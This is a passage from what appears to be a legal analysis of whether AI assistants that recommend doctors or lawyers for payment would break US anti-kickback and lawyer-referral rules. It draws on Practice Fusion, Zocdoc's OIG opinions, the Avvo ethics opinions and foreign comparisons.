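Practice Fusion ran the alert until spring 2019, and it appeared more than 230 million times. Providers who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This is weak evidence that the alert changed their decisions, because its later steps appeared only for patients already in pain. But the crime did not depend on whether the alert worked. In December 2016, Practice Fusion had shown the client data in which extended-release opioids did worst of the drug treatments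 compared, with only 39% of patients reporting less pain. A lawyer for the drug maker considered pausing the programme, but it continued.

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The total included a criminal fine of $25.4 million, the forfeiture of nearly $1 million and civil settlements of about $118.6 million. The civil settlements resolved claims about the opioid alert, thirteen other sponsored alerts and false statements made to get the software certified. Prosecutors deferred the criminal case on condition that Practice Fusion cooperate, publish documents about its conduct and have an independent body approve any sponsored alert before launch. In November 2020 Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to charges that included its payments to Practice Fusion.

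It was the first criminal case against a vendor of health records software. Because it ended in a settlement, no court ruled on whether a drop-down menu can "recommend" a drug. The alert was also shown to doctors, who had enough training to disregard it, whereas most people who ask an AI assistant to suggest a surgeon lack that training.

### Patients with private insurance

Congress extended part of the ban to private insurance in 2018 with the Eliminating Kickbacks in Recovery Act (EKRA). The offence, which Judge Bress quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Schena* (2025), is much like the older one and carries fines of up to $200,000 and up to ten years in prison for each occurrence. But EKRA covers only referrals to laboratories, recovery homes and clinical treatment facilities, which the law defines as places that treat addiction. If an assistant took money to recommend a rehabilitation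 clinic, its operator would risk prosecution regardless of who insured the user. EKRA would not cover a knee surgeon's payment for referrals of privately insured patients.

Some states go further. Section 650 of California's Business and Professions Code forbids licensed health professionals to pay or accept anything of value for referring patients, regardless of who pays for the care. It exempts advertising through a third party that does not recommend, endorse or select the professional. A page of labelled ads might qualify, but an assistant that picks three names for the user would have difficulty doing so. The exemption does not cover basic health care in any case. Section 650 applies to health professionals, not software companies, but section 445 of California's Health and Safety Code forbids anyone to refer or recommend patients to a doctor or hospital for profit.

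Federal prosecutors can also pursue referral kickbacks indirectly through the Travel Act, which makes it a federal crime to use interstate commerce for certain state-law offences, including bribery. They did so in a case about kickbacks for surgery referrals at a Dallas hospital, decided by the Fifth Circuit (2024).

### When a paid marketer becomes a referrer

Most of the recent appeals involve marketers. These decisions may matter more for AI than the cases about doctors, because an assistant's operator, like a marketer, cannot order treatment. The courts have asked whether the person paid could improperly influence whoever chooses the care.

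In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Marchetti* (2024), Judge Smith compared two earlier cases. In the first, a pacemaker salesman chose which company would monitor each patient's device, and no doctor had overruled him in 14 years. The company's per-patient payments to him were kickbacks. In the second, a public relations firm left leaflets at medical offices and earned a fee for every patient who signed up for home care. The firm was only advertising because the doctors still made their own decisions.

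Marchetti's company received more than $2 million for bringing Medicare business to a genetic testing laboratory. The court held that receiving a share of revenue was not enough to convict him. The government had to prove that he intended to improperly influence the people who made health care decisions for patients, and it had not done so for most of his work. The court upheld his conviction only because he helped redirect samples to a competing laboratory, which also paid him.

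In *United States v. Sorensen* (2025), the Seventh Circuit reversed a conviction outright. Sorensen's company sold orthopaedic braces to Medicare patients. Marketing firms advertised the braces online, phoned people who responded and, with their consent, faxed their doctors prescriptions that needed only a signature. The firms earned more than $13 million, based on the number of leads they produced. Doctors declined 80% of the orders from the larger firm. The court reasoned that the orders were proposals doctors were free to refuse, and that the firms had no special relationship with either patients or doctors to exploit.

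Mark Schena ran a laboratory that sold blood tests for allergies, and he paid marketers a percentage of the revenue they brought in. He argued that the Eliminating Kickbacks in Recovery Act (EKRA) did not apply because the marketers never dealt with patients. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument, although it agreed that paying a percentage is not in itself a crime. Schena had told his marketers to approach doctors who knew little about allergies and to describe the blood tests as far better than skin tests, which allergists preferred. The court held that paying marketers to mislead the people who make referrals was enough for a conviction. Schena was sentenced to eight years in prison.

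On this reasoning, a hospital's labelled ad below the driver's answer is probably advertising, since it leaves the choice to her. Her position would be different if she told an AI agent to find a surgeon and book the first suitable appointment. In *Sorensen*, the Seventh Circuit cited a 2013 case with a similar arrangement, in which patients had let a paid "patient advocate" pick their pharmacy and did not know which one filled their prescriptions. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction in that case.

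A list of three names in a chat falls between the two. An operator could measure how often users pick someone other than the first name, much as the judges counted unsigned prescriptions, but the Seventh Circuit refused to set a threshold. Arrangement (C) has a further problem if nothing marks the mention as paid, because a court might see the neutral tone as the kind of deception that led to Schena's conviction. The comparison is imperfect because his marketers lied about the tests, not about who was paying them. Courts also have not settled how much the word "recommending" adds, though the Fifth Circuit thought it could not be broad enough to make ordinary advertising a crime.

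### Why ban the payment itself

Supporters of the ban can argue first that paying for referrals encourages unnecessary care. Schena's laboratory tested patients for 120 allergens because that was the most its machine could process, and it billed Medicare an average of $5,200 per patient, over $4,000 more than the average laboratory. Schena also committed fraud, so these figures overstate the effect of commissions alone. But anyone who pays for referrals has a similar incentive. A surgeon who pays $300 for each new patient has a reason to operate on those who would do as well with physiotherapy, and Medicare's fixed prices make it hard to recover the fee in any other way.

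The second argument is that referral payments distort judgement. Before Congress strengthened the statute in 1977, it heard testimony that physicians often chose laboratories by the size of the kickback, as the Third Circuit recalled in *Greber*. When that happens, laboratories compete on what they pay doctors, and the better laboratory can lose. Kickbacks could do wider harm with AI, because one agreement with the operator of a popular assistant could change the advice given to millions of people on the same day, whereas a bribed doctor affects only his own patients. As with advertising rules, regulators could enforce a ban without judging which surgeon is best.

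Critics object that intent is hard to prove. In *Sorensen*, a jury convicted the defendant, the trial judge called the evidence of willfulness a "close call", and the appeals court threw the case out. But Practice Fusion's staff, who knew enough to leave their sales estimate out of the proposal, discussed it freely in emails, and this allowed prosecutors to prove what the payment was for. Careful paperwork doesn't always prevent a conviction either. Legal Tech Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Upholds Boston Heart Kickback Convictions in Anti-Kickback Scheme* (August 2026) reported that laboratory executives and sales representatives lost their appeals even though the payments to doctors had gone through formally documented management companies. An AI assistant's operator would leave more evidence than a conversation between two doctors does, including contracts, ranking code and system prompts, though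 a preference instilled in training would be harder to trace.

A more serious weakness is that the rules depend on who pays for the care. The same paid answer could be a federal crime when a 70-year-old on Medicare reads it and legal when the driver does. Companies that pay for referrals can exploit the difference. When lawyers questioned the deal in *Marchetti*, the laboratory switched to a share of non-federal revenue plus a monthly amount for each active sales representative, then helped the marketers justify the same total as before. One activity report listed visits to doctors with apparently invented names, such as Chipotle and Lettuce. The state laws and EKRA reduce these differences, and an operator that cannot tell how its users are insured would be wise to follow the strictest rule for all of them. Even then, the ban would not cover the driver's financial adviser, and her lawyer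 would fall under separate professional rules.

Critics also fear that the ban discourages useful directories. Patients need some way to find a surgeon, and somebody has to pay for it. Read literally, *Greber* makes a large part of the industry criminal. A health care lawyer quoted in the LSU Law Center's *The Everyone-Does-It Defense* complained in 1990 that under this case law "everybody goes to jail". According to *EKRA After Schena*, by the law firm BKLW, the 2018 act "detonated" the business models of addiction treatment referral networks and gave them little guidance on how to comply.

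The reply is that the law is more flexible than *Greber* suggests. Courts have protected ordinary advertising, and a company can ask the Office of Inspector General for an opinion before it launches. In a 1999 rule, the office wrote that Congress expected the safe harbors to change with business practices and technology. Regulators could write a safe harbor for AI assistants that allowed a modest profit but no payment for rank. Until they do, an operator without good lawyers may decide that naming doctors is not worth the risk.

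A new safe harbor would not deal with ownership. The Seventh Circuit noted in *Sorensen* that if the brace seller, the manufacturer and the advertisers had all worked for one company, their conduct would apparently not have been a federal crime, because the statute exempts what employers pay genuine employees. Similarly, an AI company that risks prosecution by charging clinics for patients might avoid that risk by buying the clinics and recommending them. A strict ban on payments could therefore push operators from arrangement (B) to arrangement (D), where the operator has just as much reason to make the assistant favour one surgeon but receives no outside payment that could be prosecuted.

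## How US regulators reviewed a doctor-booking algorithm

The OIG has twice reviewed a business that resembles arrangement (B), in which only doctors who agree to pay a fee per booking can appear. The OIG does not name the companies that request its opinions, but Zocdoc has said publicly that it requested both. The later opinion is a close precedent for AI recommendations because it covers a machine-learning system that ranks paying doctors.

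Zocdoc originally charged doctors a flat subscription, but in April 2018 it began switching, state by state, to prices that depended more on use, so that more doctors could afford to join. A charge per patient looks much more like a kickback than a subscription does, so in the states with new prices Zocdoc stopped patients from booking if they said they were on Medicare, Medicaid or another federal programme. It then asked the health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) whether it could let them book again. In September 2019, the OIG said in *Advisory Opinion 19-04* that it would not impose sanctions. That month Zocdoc reopened booking to Medicare patients in all eight states with the new prices, but to Medicaid patients in only four, because some states had similar laws of their own.

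By 2023 Zocdoc had changed its fees again and wanted to change its search results. The OIG examined both changes in *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 23-04* (2023).

### What doctors pay for

Under the 2023 arrangement, Zocdoc charges a doctor each time a new patient books. It sets the fee in advance, using valuations from an independent firm. The fee varies with the doctor's specialty and location but not with the patient's insurance. Zocdoc certified that the fee does not exceed fair market value, which is roughly what the service would cost if neither side had an interest in referrals. Doctors pay nothing for returning patients, or if either side cancels within 24 hours after the booking is made.

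Doctors can also cap their monthly spending. If the fee were $100, a surgeon with a $500 cap could receive five new patients through Zocdoc before the cap took effect. She can set a cap for herself, her practice or a whole health system, but not for Medicaid patients alone.

Zocdoc sells banner ads separately, which appear above or beside the search results and on other websites. Doctors bid for them in an auction and pay per view or per click. A chiropractor can bid different amounts for searches for "chiropractor" and "back pain". Zocdoc labels the ads as sponsored, and an expert it hired concluded that the vast majority of Medicare enrollees would recognise them as paid. In 2019 Zocdoc had also promised bolder lettering and conspicuous colours for users it knew were on a federal programme, according to *OIG Advisory Opinion Permits Charging Per-Click and Per-Booking Fees*, by the law firm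 Manatt.

### How the algorithm ranks doctors

The opinion calls Zocdoc's ordinary search results "organic", although every doctor in them has agreed to pay for bookings. Zocdoc filters the doctors by what the patient asks for, such as type of care, insurance plan, area and time. An algorithm then ranks them using more than 180 criteria, including the reason for the visit, the time of the search, and the doctor's location and star rating. None of these criteria has a fixed weight. The algorithm learns from clicks and bookings what patients tend to prefer for each kind of search.

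The algorithm learns patients' preferences for characteristics, not for individual doctors. In the OIG's example, patients mostly choose doctors within five miles, so a doctor with appointments at a nearby office ranks above more distant ones. A week later she has openings only at a second office farther away, and she drops below the doctors who are still close. Her own record of clicks does not affect her rank in either week. A doctor whom few patients chose last year can therefore rise as soon as her ratings or cancellation rate improves.

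At the time of the opinion, a doctor who reached her spending cap disappeared from the results until the end of the month. Zocdoc proposed to keep her visible to users who said they were on a federal programme and to those who did not give their insurance. They could open her profile but not book. A note beside her name would say that she had no availability on Zocdoc for their search. An icon would open a longer explanation that her availability might have changed or she might have temporarily limited her bookings through Zocdoc, and that she might still see patients who contacted her directly. Users could use a "Notify Me" button to be alerted when she had appointments again.

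As the opinion describes it, this explanation leaves out the fact that the limit is on the doctor's spending. The change also does not apply to people with private insurance. If the Ohio driver entered her employer's plan, a surgeon who had reached his spending limit would not appear in her results.

Because new patients cannot book capped doctors, the algorithm would also learn from how often patients click on those doctors' profiles and on "Notify Me." If patients tend to skip doctors they cannot book, the algorithm may start ranking those doctors lower. A surgeon would then rank lower because she had limited what she would pay, even though nobody at Zocdoc had programmed the algorithm to consider money. Zocdoc said it did not know whether this would happen. The OIG warned in a footnote that it could happen routinely and would contradict Zocdoc's certification that neither payments nor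 caps affect the order.

The OIG still issued a favourable opinion. Its reasoning is probably weakest where it accepted the company's promise about the algorithm's results, because the company could not predict them. The law firm ArentFox Schiff was stricter in *OIG Again Concludes That Online Health Care Provider Marketplace Does Not Violate...*, warning other companies that someone could infer an unlawful kickback if an algorithm favours providers who have a financial relationship with its owner.

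### Why the OIG imposed no sanctions

The OIG reasoned that the fees came under the Anti-Kickback Statute because doctors pay Zocdoc both to arrange for their services, through the booking function, and to recommend them, simply by listing them. This is a broad reading of "recommend", and hard to reconcile with the Fifth Circuit's view that the word cannot make ordinary advertising a crime. No safe harbor applied, so the payments would be prohibited remuneration if the parties had the required intent. But the OIG may decline to impose sanctions when it considers the risk of fraud and abuse low enough, and it did so here because of the following safeguards.

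- Zocdoc sets its booking fees in advance, at no more than fair market value, and ignores patients' insurance and the value of any federal business.
- For users on federal programmes, and those who do not give their insurance, payments and caps do not affect which doctors appear or in what order.
- Zocdoc provides no medical care, has no affiliation with the doctors it lists and "does not expressly recommend any particular Provider". The OIG is more suspicious of "white coat" marketing, in which health professionals promote services to patients who trust them.
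- Patients have to visit Zocdoc or another website to see the ads, which carry clear labels. Zocdoc does not target people on federal programmes.
- The marketing promotes doctors and not particular treatments.
- Anyone can use the site, and Zocdoc uses insurance details only to find doctors who accept the plan and to save paperwork.
- Zocdoc tells users that doctors pay for new-patient bookings, so they are less likely to think that the list includes every doctor available. The notes about capped doctors serve a similar purpose.
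- Patients on federal programmes receive nothing of value beyond the booking service itself.

The last safeguard also matters under a separate law, which sets civil penalties for giving Medicare or Medicaid patients something of value that is likely to influence their choice of provider. In 2019 the OIG thought free use of Zocdoc would not influence that choice. By 2023 the OIG thought it could, but again declined to impose sanctions.

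### Testing an AI assistant against the same facts

An AI company could easily match several of these facts. It could hire a valuer, fix a fee per booking in advance and charge it regardless of insurance. It could tell users that the doctors pay, preferably in fixed text on the screen, since a model might leave the notice out of its reply. Most AI companies do not treat patients or own clinics, though a company that chose arrangement (D) would lose that safeguard.

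Zocdoc certified that it does not expressly recommend any doctor, which would be much harder for the operator of an AI assistant to certify. In 2019 Zocdoc's search returned up to 200 doctors, according to Manatt, and left the choice to the patient. Someone who asks an assistant for a knee surgeon usually wants a few names with reasons. "Dr. Lee would be a good choice for a torn ligament" is an express recommendation on any ordinary reading, so an operator whose assistant wrote it could not give the same certification. Google's position would depend on how Gemini presents what it finds. Showing Zocdoc's full list in Zocdoc's order would add little to what the OIG reviewed, but picking three doctors and explaining why they suit the user would be an express recommendation.

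An operator could instead stop the model from choosing. In *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 21-20* (2021), the OIG reviewed a proposed search site for home-based care, where providers would pay a monthly fee plus a charge for each click. The site would list every paying provider who met the patient's criteria, and patients could sort the list alphabetically or by closeness of match, distance or star rating. Providers could not cap their fees, which avoids Zocdoc's difficulty. If no paying provider matched, the site would list ones who did not pay. The OIG considered the risk minimal. An assistant could work the same way, gathering the driver's criteria in conversation and then giving her a list to sort, but she would lose the judgement she probably wanted from an assistant.

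It would also be hard to make a language model rank doctors by their characteristics alone, because its training text may favour well-known names. The operator could reduce this bias by hiding the names and giving the model only ratings, distances and appointment times. Training the model on completed bookings could also bias it. If only paying doctors can be booked, the model may learn to prefer them, much as Zocdoc's algorithm might learn to demote doctors with caps.

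Zocdoc's patients can specify the kind of care they want before they search, whereas an AI assistant often helps its users decide what care to seek. If the driver describes her knee, the assistant might suggest a surgeon, a physiotherapist or a scan. Because Zocdoc's fees vary by specialty, an operator paid on the same scale could earn more from one suggestion than from another, even if every fee was fixed in advance and did not depend on her insurance. The OIG had no reason to consider this incentive when reviewing a search engine. An assistant that advised a scan and then named a paying clinic would also be promoting a particular service, which Zocdoc's marketing does not do.

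An operator could truthfully certify some of the other facts and still pose the risks those facts are meant to rule out. An AI company is not a doctor, but a user may trust an assistant that has just explained her scan almost as much as she would trust a doctor. She starts the conversation, as Zocdoc's patients do, but the assistant can bring up a clinic she did not ask about. A free assistant may also help her with letters and tax forms, which gives her far more than a booking service does. This should matter less if the help does not depend on which doctor she picks.

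AI agents raise a further problem because they can book as well as recommend. When Gemini's booking feature launched, EMARKETER reported that support for Gemini Spark, Google's agent, would follow within weeks. The closer precedent for an agent may be *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 26-15* (2026), the unfavourable opinion on the software that hospitals used to find home health agencies. Unlike Zocdoc, which lists only doctors who pay, that software also listed agencies that did not pay, but the paying agencies could answer faster and so won the patients. An agent told to book the earliest appointment would similarly pass over any surgeon it could not book online, however good the surgeon was.

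Labelled ads below an answer, as in arrangement (A), come closer to what the OIG has accepted. In the 2021 opinion, it concluded that ad space on the home-care site would not amount to a recommendation. The site would charge a flat monthly fee, accept nearly any advertiser, disclaim any endorsement and show every user the same ads without using their data. ChatGPT's ads would not meet this standard, because OpenAI uses the conversation and advertisers' bids to select them. They are more like Zocdoc's banners, which doctors also buy by auction and which appear when they match a search. The OIG acknowledged that patients could take those banners for recommendations, but thought the "sponsored" label made patients less likely to assume Zocdoc had picked the doctors for quality.

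### The limits of Zocdoc's protection

Each of Zocdoc's opinions protects only the company that requested it, so another operator could not rely on them even if its facts were identical. They do not cover Google, or Yelp, whose AI chatbot also offers Zocdoc bookings (Fred Pennic, 2026, *Yelp Partners with Zocdoc to Launch Real-Time Healthcare Appointment Booking*). The 2023 opinion does not address state law, and it binds no agency outside the health department, so it would not stop the Department of Justice from bringing a case.

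The OIG also relied entirely on the facts Zocdoc certified, without investigating them independently, and the law bars it from saying whether a price is fair market value. Zocdoc loses the protection if it left out or misrepresented material facts, or if its practice departs from what it described. An AI operator that replaces its model every few months would find it hard to keep its practice consistent with its description, since each new model might choose doctors differently.

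In the opening footnote of its 2023 opinion, the OIG wrote that it had learned that parts of Zocdoc's existing business "may have differed" from what Zocdoc described in 2019, and that the 2019 opinion would not apply to any operations inconsistent with what Zocdoc had certified. The OIG did not say which parts, but spending caps are a plausible candidate. In the 2019 opinion, it had relied on the fact that fees did not affect how often a doctor appeared in the results. According to ArentFox Schiff, Zocdoc added the caps after that opinion. A doctor who reached her cap then stopped appearing in the results for the rest of the month.

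## How lawyers may and may not pay for recommendations

American lawyers work under a rule that falls between the advertising rules and the Anti-Kickback Statute. A lawyer may pay someone to advertise her services but, with a few exceptions, not to recommend them. The rule applies no matter who pays the client's bill, so it would cover the Ohio driver's injury claim, whereas the Anti-Kickback Statute does not cover the treatment of her knee. But the lawyers' rule binds only lawyers, not the businesses they pay. If an injury firm bought a favourable mention in an AI assistant's answer, the state could discipline the firm's lawyers but ordinarily not the assistant's operator.

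### What counts as a recommendation

States adapt the American Bar Association's Model Rules into binding rules of their own. *Recent amendments to Rules 7.1 — 7.5 of the ABA Model Rules* (Gleason, 2018) reproduces Model Rule 7.2(b) with its official comments. The rule forbids lawyers to give anything of value to a person for recommending their services, with five exceptions. Lawyers may pay the reasonable cost of advertising. They may pay the usual charges of a legal service plan, or of a referral service that is non-profit or officially approved. They may buy another lawyer's practice. They may agree with another professional to send each other clients, if the agreement isn't exclusive and the client knows about it. And they may give a small thank-you gift that nobody expected as payment.

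Under comment 2, a message recommends a lawyer if it "endorses or vouches for" her skill, qualifications, character or anything else that bears on her work. A directory that merely lists lawyers by field does not recommend them. So a card with a law firm's name and phone number is advertising, but "this firm is very good with crash cases" is a recommendation, which the firm may not pay for.

Under Comment 5, a lawyer may buy leads from a lead generator that does not recommend the lawyer. The lead generator also may not state, imply or create a reasonable impression that it is recommending the lawyer, that the lawyer hasn't paid for the referral, or that it has analysed the person's legal problem when deciding which lawyer should get the referral.

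The last condition is the hardest for an AI assistant to meet. Suppose the driver spends ten minutes describing the crash. The assistant explains how shared fault could reduce her compensation, asks what the other driver's insurer has offered, and then names a law firm. She will assume that it picked the firm with her case in mind. The firm may not pay if she is right, because it would be paying for a recommendation, or if the assistant took the next name from a list of paying firms, because she would have been misled.

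Lead-generation websites can avoid the problem by asking only for a location and a field of law and passing the details on. According to a Mondaq discussion of New York's version of the comment, a service goes too far if it asks for a description of the client's legal problem and works out from it that the client needs an experienced divorce lawyer who knows about custody. An assistant could choose the firm without using anything the driver had told it, but it would still have to convince the driver that it had done so.

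A labelled ad below the answer is easier to defend, because lawyers may pay for internet advertising. OpenAI now accepts US legal advertisers and uses the conversation to select ads, so a regulator could ask whether the driver would reasonably think OpenAI had studied her case and chosen the firm for her. But search engines also match ads to what people type, and lawyers have long bought those ads. The firm would probably be safe as long as its ad did not suggest that it had been chosen for her personally.

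### Splitting the fee

Lawyers do pay one another for clients. A family lawyer who hears about the driver's crash might refer her to an injury specialist and later take part of the fee. Model Rule 1.5(e) allows this on three conditions, according to the ABA Journal's *Sharing fees with a lawyer outside the firm is OK*. Each lawyer's share must match the work that lawyer did, unless both take joint responsibility for the case. The client must agree to the arrangement, including the shares, and the agreement must be confirmed in writing. The total fee must be reasonable.

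Legal News reports that under the ABA's Formal Opinion 474 (2016), a lawyer who refers a case and shares the fee has also undertaken to represent the client. If the family lawyer's firm acts for the other driver's insurer, he may not accept the fee without the client's informed written consent, and some conflicts are so serious that he may not accept it even with consent. Lawyers also have duties when they earn nothing from a referral. The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2016-1* (2016) allows a lawyer with a conflict to refer a prospective client elsewhere, but expects him to act in good faith and suggest lawyers who are competent in the field.

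An AI company cannot take joint responsibility for a lawsuit, and even if it could, Rule 5.4(a) would bar a lawyer from sharing the fee with it. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-505.4. Professional independence of a lawyer* is a typical version of the rule. Under it, a lawyer "shall not share legal fees with a nonlawyer", with a few exceptions, such as payments to a dead lawyer's estate. The rule exists to protect the lawyer's independent judgement. An operator that took 20% of the driver's legal fee might want her lawyer to settle quickly, or might send her to whichever firm charged most.

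Rule 5.4 also stops most American law firms from having outside owners, which makes arrangement (D) much harder for lawyers than for doctors. In most states an AI company could not buy the driver's law firm the way it might buy a clinic.

The rules do not always tie payment to responsibility. New Jersey, for example, lets lawyers it has certified as specialists pay a referral fee to a lawyer who did none of the work, as the state's Supreme Court noted in 2025.

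### The Avvo opinions

Avvo, a website that rated lawyers, tested these rules by selling legal work at fixed prices. When a client bought a $149 document review, Avvo collected the money, paid all of it to the lawyer and then, in a separate transaction, charged the lawyer a $40 "marketing fee". The fees ranged from $10 on a $39 service to $400 on a $2,995 service.

In the New Jersey Advisory Committee on Professional Ethics' *Lawyers Participating in Impermissible Lawyer Referral Services* (2017), three committees appointed by the state's supreme court concluded that the marketing fee Avvo charged lawyers was really a referral fee. Lawyers owed it only after finishing a job for a client Avvo had supplied, and it rose with the price of the legal work, whereas advertising doesn't normally cost more when the customer buys more. Avvo replied that expensive services cost more to market, but the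 committees were not convinced. They also found that the lawyers were sharing fees with a nonlawyer. They saw no sign that Avvo interfered with the lawyers' judgement, but the ban on sharing fees had no exception for harmless cases.

The New Jersey committees let lawyers pay a flat amount for each enquiry, whether or not the person hired them. In a notice to lawyers, New Jersey Courts (2023) warned that some companies have since disguised the forbidden charge per client as the price of case management software, much as Greber had called his payments to doctors an "interpretation fee".

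The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1132* (2017) accepted that Avvo did not select a lawyer for anyone, because it showed clients all the participating lawyers in their area and field, in a random order that changed at least once an hour. But Avvo also scored lawyers from 1 ("Extreme Caution") to 10 ("Superb"), advertised them as "highly qualified" and offered a refund to any dissatisfied client. The association's committee concluded that Avvo was vouching for every participating lawyer, despite its warning that a rating was "not an endorsement of any particular lawyer". An AI operator whose system praises a lawyer should therefore not expect a disclaimer to protect it much.

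Eight states issued opinions against Avvo's service, and the company shut it down, according to JD Supra's *Avvo Shuts Down its Legal Services Product in Wake of Ethics Opinions*. Under New Jersey's approach, an assistant's operator could charge the driver's lawyer for an enquiry but not for a signed client. Under New York's approach, even a flat fee would be improper if the assistant had praised the lawyer.

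### When an algorithm picks the lawyer

The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1213* (2021) applied New York's test to a service that used software to choose lawyers for people with traffic tickets. The client uploaded the ticket, and an algorithm found "the best local traffic lawyer for their case", based on success rates, location, fees and customer service. The opinion concluded that lawyers could not pay to take part, because the service was vouching for whomever it chose.

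The same opinion contrasts this with a service the committee approved in 2017, which sent each client to the next lawyer in the queue for the right area and field, in order of registration. The service had to tell clients that lawyers paid to be listed, that it had not vetted them beyond checks such as their good standing, and that it did not consider the chosen lawyer the best or right one. In New York, lawyers may therefore pay such a service only if it has not assessed how good they are.

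The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* 22-02 distinguishes traditional referral services from matching services by whether they use discretion. In a traditional referral service, someone answers the phone and decides which lawyer suits the caller. A for-profit matching service may comply with the rules if it matches clients with lawyers automatically and without discretion. A language model fits neither description well. It runs automatically, but when it compares the driver's story with what it has read about three law firms, it does much of what the person on the phone does.

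Missouri appears stricter about payment. According to Ezel's *Legal Ethics Opinions*, a July 2025 Missouri opinion lets lawyers pay a company per lead for matching them with clients only if the company is a qualified service registered with the state's disciplinary office.

The closest recent decision on AI is the New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 1294* (March 2026). It concerns a platform where people record their experiences at work. With the user's consent, an algorithm scores the entries and flags possible claims, such as discrimination. Employment lawyers see the entries without names and spend prepaid credits to ask for an introduction. The platform then asks the user whether it may share her contact details, generally with the first lawyer who responded.

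The committee allowed the payments on three conditions. The platform must choose lawyers by neutral, mechanical criteria that it explains to users. It must state expressly that it does not endorse or recommend any lawyer. The price must not depend on whether the user hires the lawyer or on how much the lawyer earns. The algorithm analyses people's legal problems, which seems to conflict with comment 5. There is probably no conflict, because the algorithm uses the analysis to spot a claim and not to decide which lawyer gets it, but the committee did not discuss the point.

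An AI assistant could copy this design. It could tell the driver she may have a claim, ask whether she wants a lawyer to contact her, and pass her to the first firm that responds. It would have to get her consent before she told it anything confidential, and a clause in the terms of service would not be enough. The committee reasoned that the platform in effect acts as the agent of the lawyer who eventually contacts the user, so the user already has some of a client's rights to confidentiality. Most people, though, would have told an assistant about their crash well before it brought up a lawyer.

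No bar opinion or court ruling published by early December 2026 appears to address lawyer recommendations by general AI assistants or lawyers' ads in chatbots. Existing guidance mostly covers tools that lawyers use themselves. The Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion No 2026-208* (2026), which deals with law firms' chatbots, says there has been "little analysis" of the ethical issues these chatbots may raise. A 2024 Florida opinion, listed by Internet for Lawyers, applies the advertising rules to chatbots on lawyers' websites.

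### California's certified referral services

California also forbids any person or company to operate for the purpose of referring potential clients to lawyers unless it registers with the State Bar and meets minimum standards (Business and Professions Code, section 6155). One of these standards is that the lawyers on its list must carry malpractice insurance, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco.

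In the main case on the statute, LegalMatch, a website that sold subscriptions to lawyers, sued one of them, Dorian Jackson, for unpaid fees. Jackson replied that the contract was illegal because LegalMatch was an uncertified referral service. LegalMatch sent each user's details to subscribing lawyers in the right place and field. It did not examine the legal problem, and users could type "gibberish" into some of the boxes. The trial court held that LegalMatch was not making referrals because it exercised no legal judgement.

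In *Jackson v. LegalMatch.com* (2019), the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It held that directing or sending a potential client to a lawyer is a referral, even if the referrer exercises no judgement. The legislature wrote section 6155 as an exception to older laws against "ambulance chasers", who signed up injured people in hospital and sold their cases. The court quoted a 1950 opinion warning that such people look for the lawyer who will "pay the most for a case" rather than the most competent one. It thought a narrower definition of referral would defeat the statute's purpose.

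A mechanical queue helps a New York service because it involves no judgement, but in California the service would still be making referrals and would need a certificate. Blawg401's *The LegalMatch.com Saga Rumbles On* reports that LegalMatch obtained one in September 2020.

Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 37 has let consumers misled by a lawyer's advertising sue for between $5,000 and $100,000 per violation, or three times their actual losses if that is more (Shaffie, Brown and Favish, 2026, *California tightens reins on attorney advertising*). They must complain to the State Bar first, and the matter ends if the advertiser withdraws the ad within nine days. The same article reports that only two kinds of paid solicitation are now protected: certified referral services, and joint advertising that names the lawyers a consumer can choose from and for which those lawyers expressly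 accept liability. Accepting liability would be quite risky for a lawyer if a model wrote the text afresh for each user.

### England and South Korea

England and Wales went further and banned referral fees in injury cases. Since April 2013, the Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012 has barred solicitors, barristers, insurers and claims management companies from paying or receiving them. Regulators enforce the ban, and breaking it is not a crime. The solicitors' regulator treats a suspicious payment as a referral fee unless the firm shows that it was for something else, so the regulator, unlike an American prosecutor, does not have to prove intent.

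The ban's effect is hard to tell. Motor injury claims registered with the government fell from about 818,000 in the year before the ban to about 773,000 in the year after. But other reforms that took effect the same spring, including a sharp cut in the fees solicitors could recover for small motor claims, gave law firms separate reasons to want fewer cases. Several motor insurers also set up law firms, as English law allows, which let them profit from injury cases without selling them. This is arrangement (D), and it suggests that a ban on referral fees works better alongside a limit on ownership such as Rule 5.4.

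In South Korea the dispute was over advertising. Lawyers paid LawTalk, a website launched in 2014, a monthly fee to appear prominently, and LawTalk took no commission on cases. This arrangement would probably have been lawful in New Jersey. In 2021 the Korean Bar Association changed its rules to stop members from joining such platforms. The Constitutional Court struck down key parts of the new rules in May 2022, but the association still disciplined 123 lawyers for using LawTalk. The justice ministry cancelled those sanctions in September 2023, but by then roughly half of LawTalk's lawyers had left.

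### Whom the compromise protects

Supporters of the American compromise can argue that it keeps the useful part of *Bates*, the decision that let lawyers advertise. A new firm can still advertise and state its prices, but nobody can buy the trust people place in a recommendation. That trust matters more for lawyers than for most services, because someone who has been in one car crash has no earlier lawyer to compare with. The rule also restricts only payment, so an assistant that takes no money from lawyers can study the driver's case, compare firms' records and name the one it thinks best without causing any lawyer to break Rule 7.2.

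Critics think the rules mostly protect lawyers. Above the Law's *New York State Bar Association Sides Against Consumers* (2017) accused bar associations of trying to "snuff out" technology that helps people get legal services. The New York County Lawyers' Association makes a more detailed case from inside the profession in its *Report of the NYCLA Task Force on For-Profit, Online Legal Matching Services*. The report estimates that at least half of middle-class Americans get inadequate help or none with their legal problems, while typical small-firm lawyers who serve individuals do only 2.3 hours of legal work a day. It argues that the rules discourage matching services from rating lawyers, even when the ratings are sound, and keep investors away.

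The report also notes that referrals can be a significant source of revenue for local bar associations. Rule 7.2 lets lawyers pay non-profit referral services, so the profession has a conflict of interest when it decides whether commercial rivals may charge for the same service. The task force would let lawyers pay for-profit matching services that prominently disclose how they choose and rate lawyers. Ratings would need a genuine basis beyond payment, and the service could not interfere with the lawyer's judgement or fees.

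The figures on unmet legal need do not show how much of that need results from the referral rules. Many people go without a lawyer because they cannot afford one, as the task force acknowledges. Others don't realise that their problem is legal, or don't know how to find a lawyer, and a free AI assistant could help them without any payment from lawyers. The committee that ruled against Avvo conceded that the service seemed to fill a need, but said that access to justice was a policy question outside its role.

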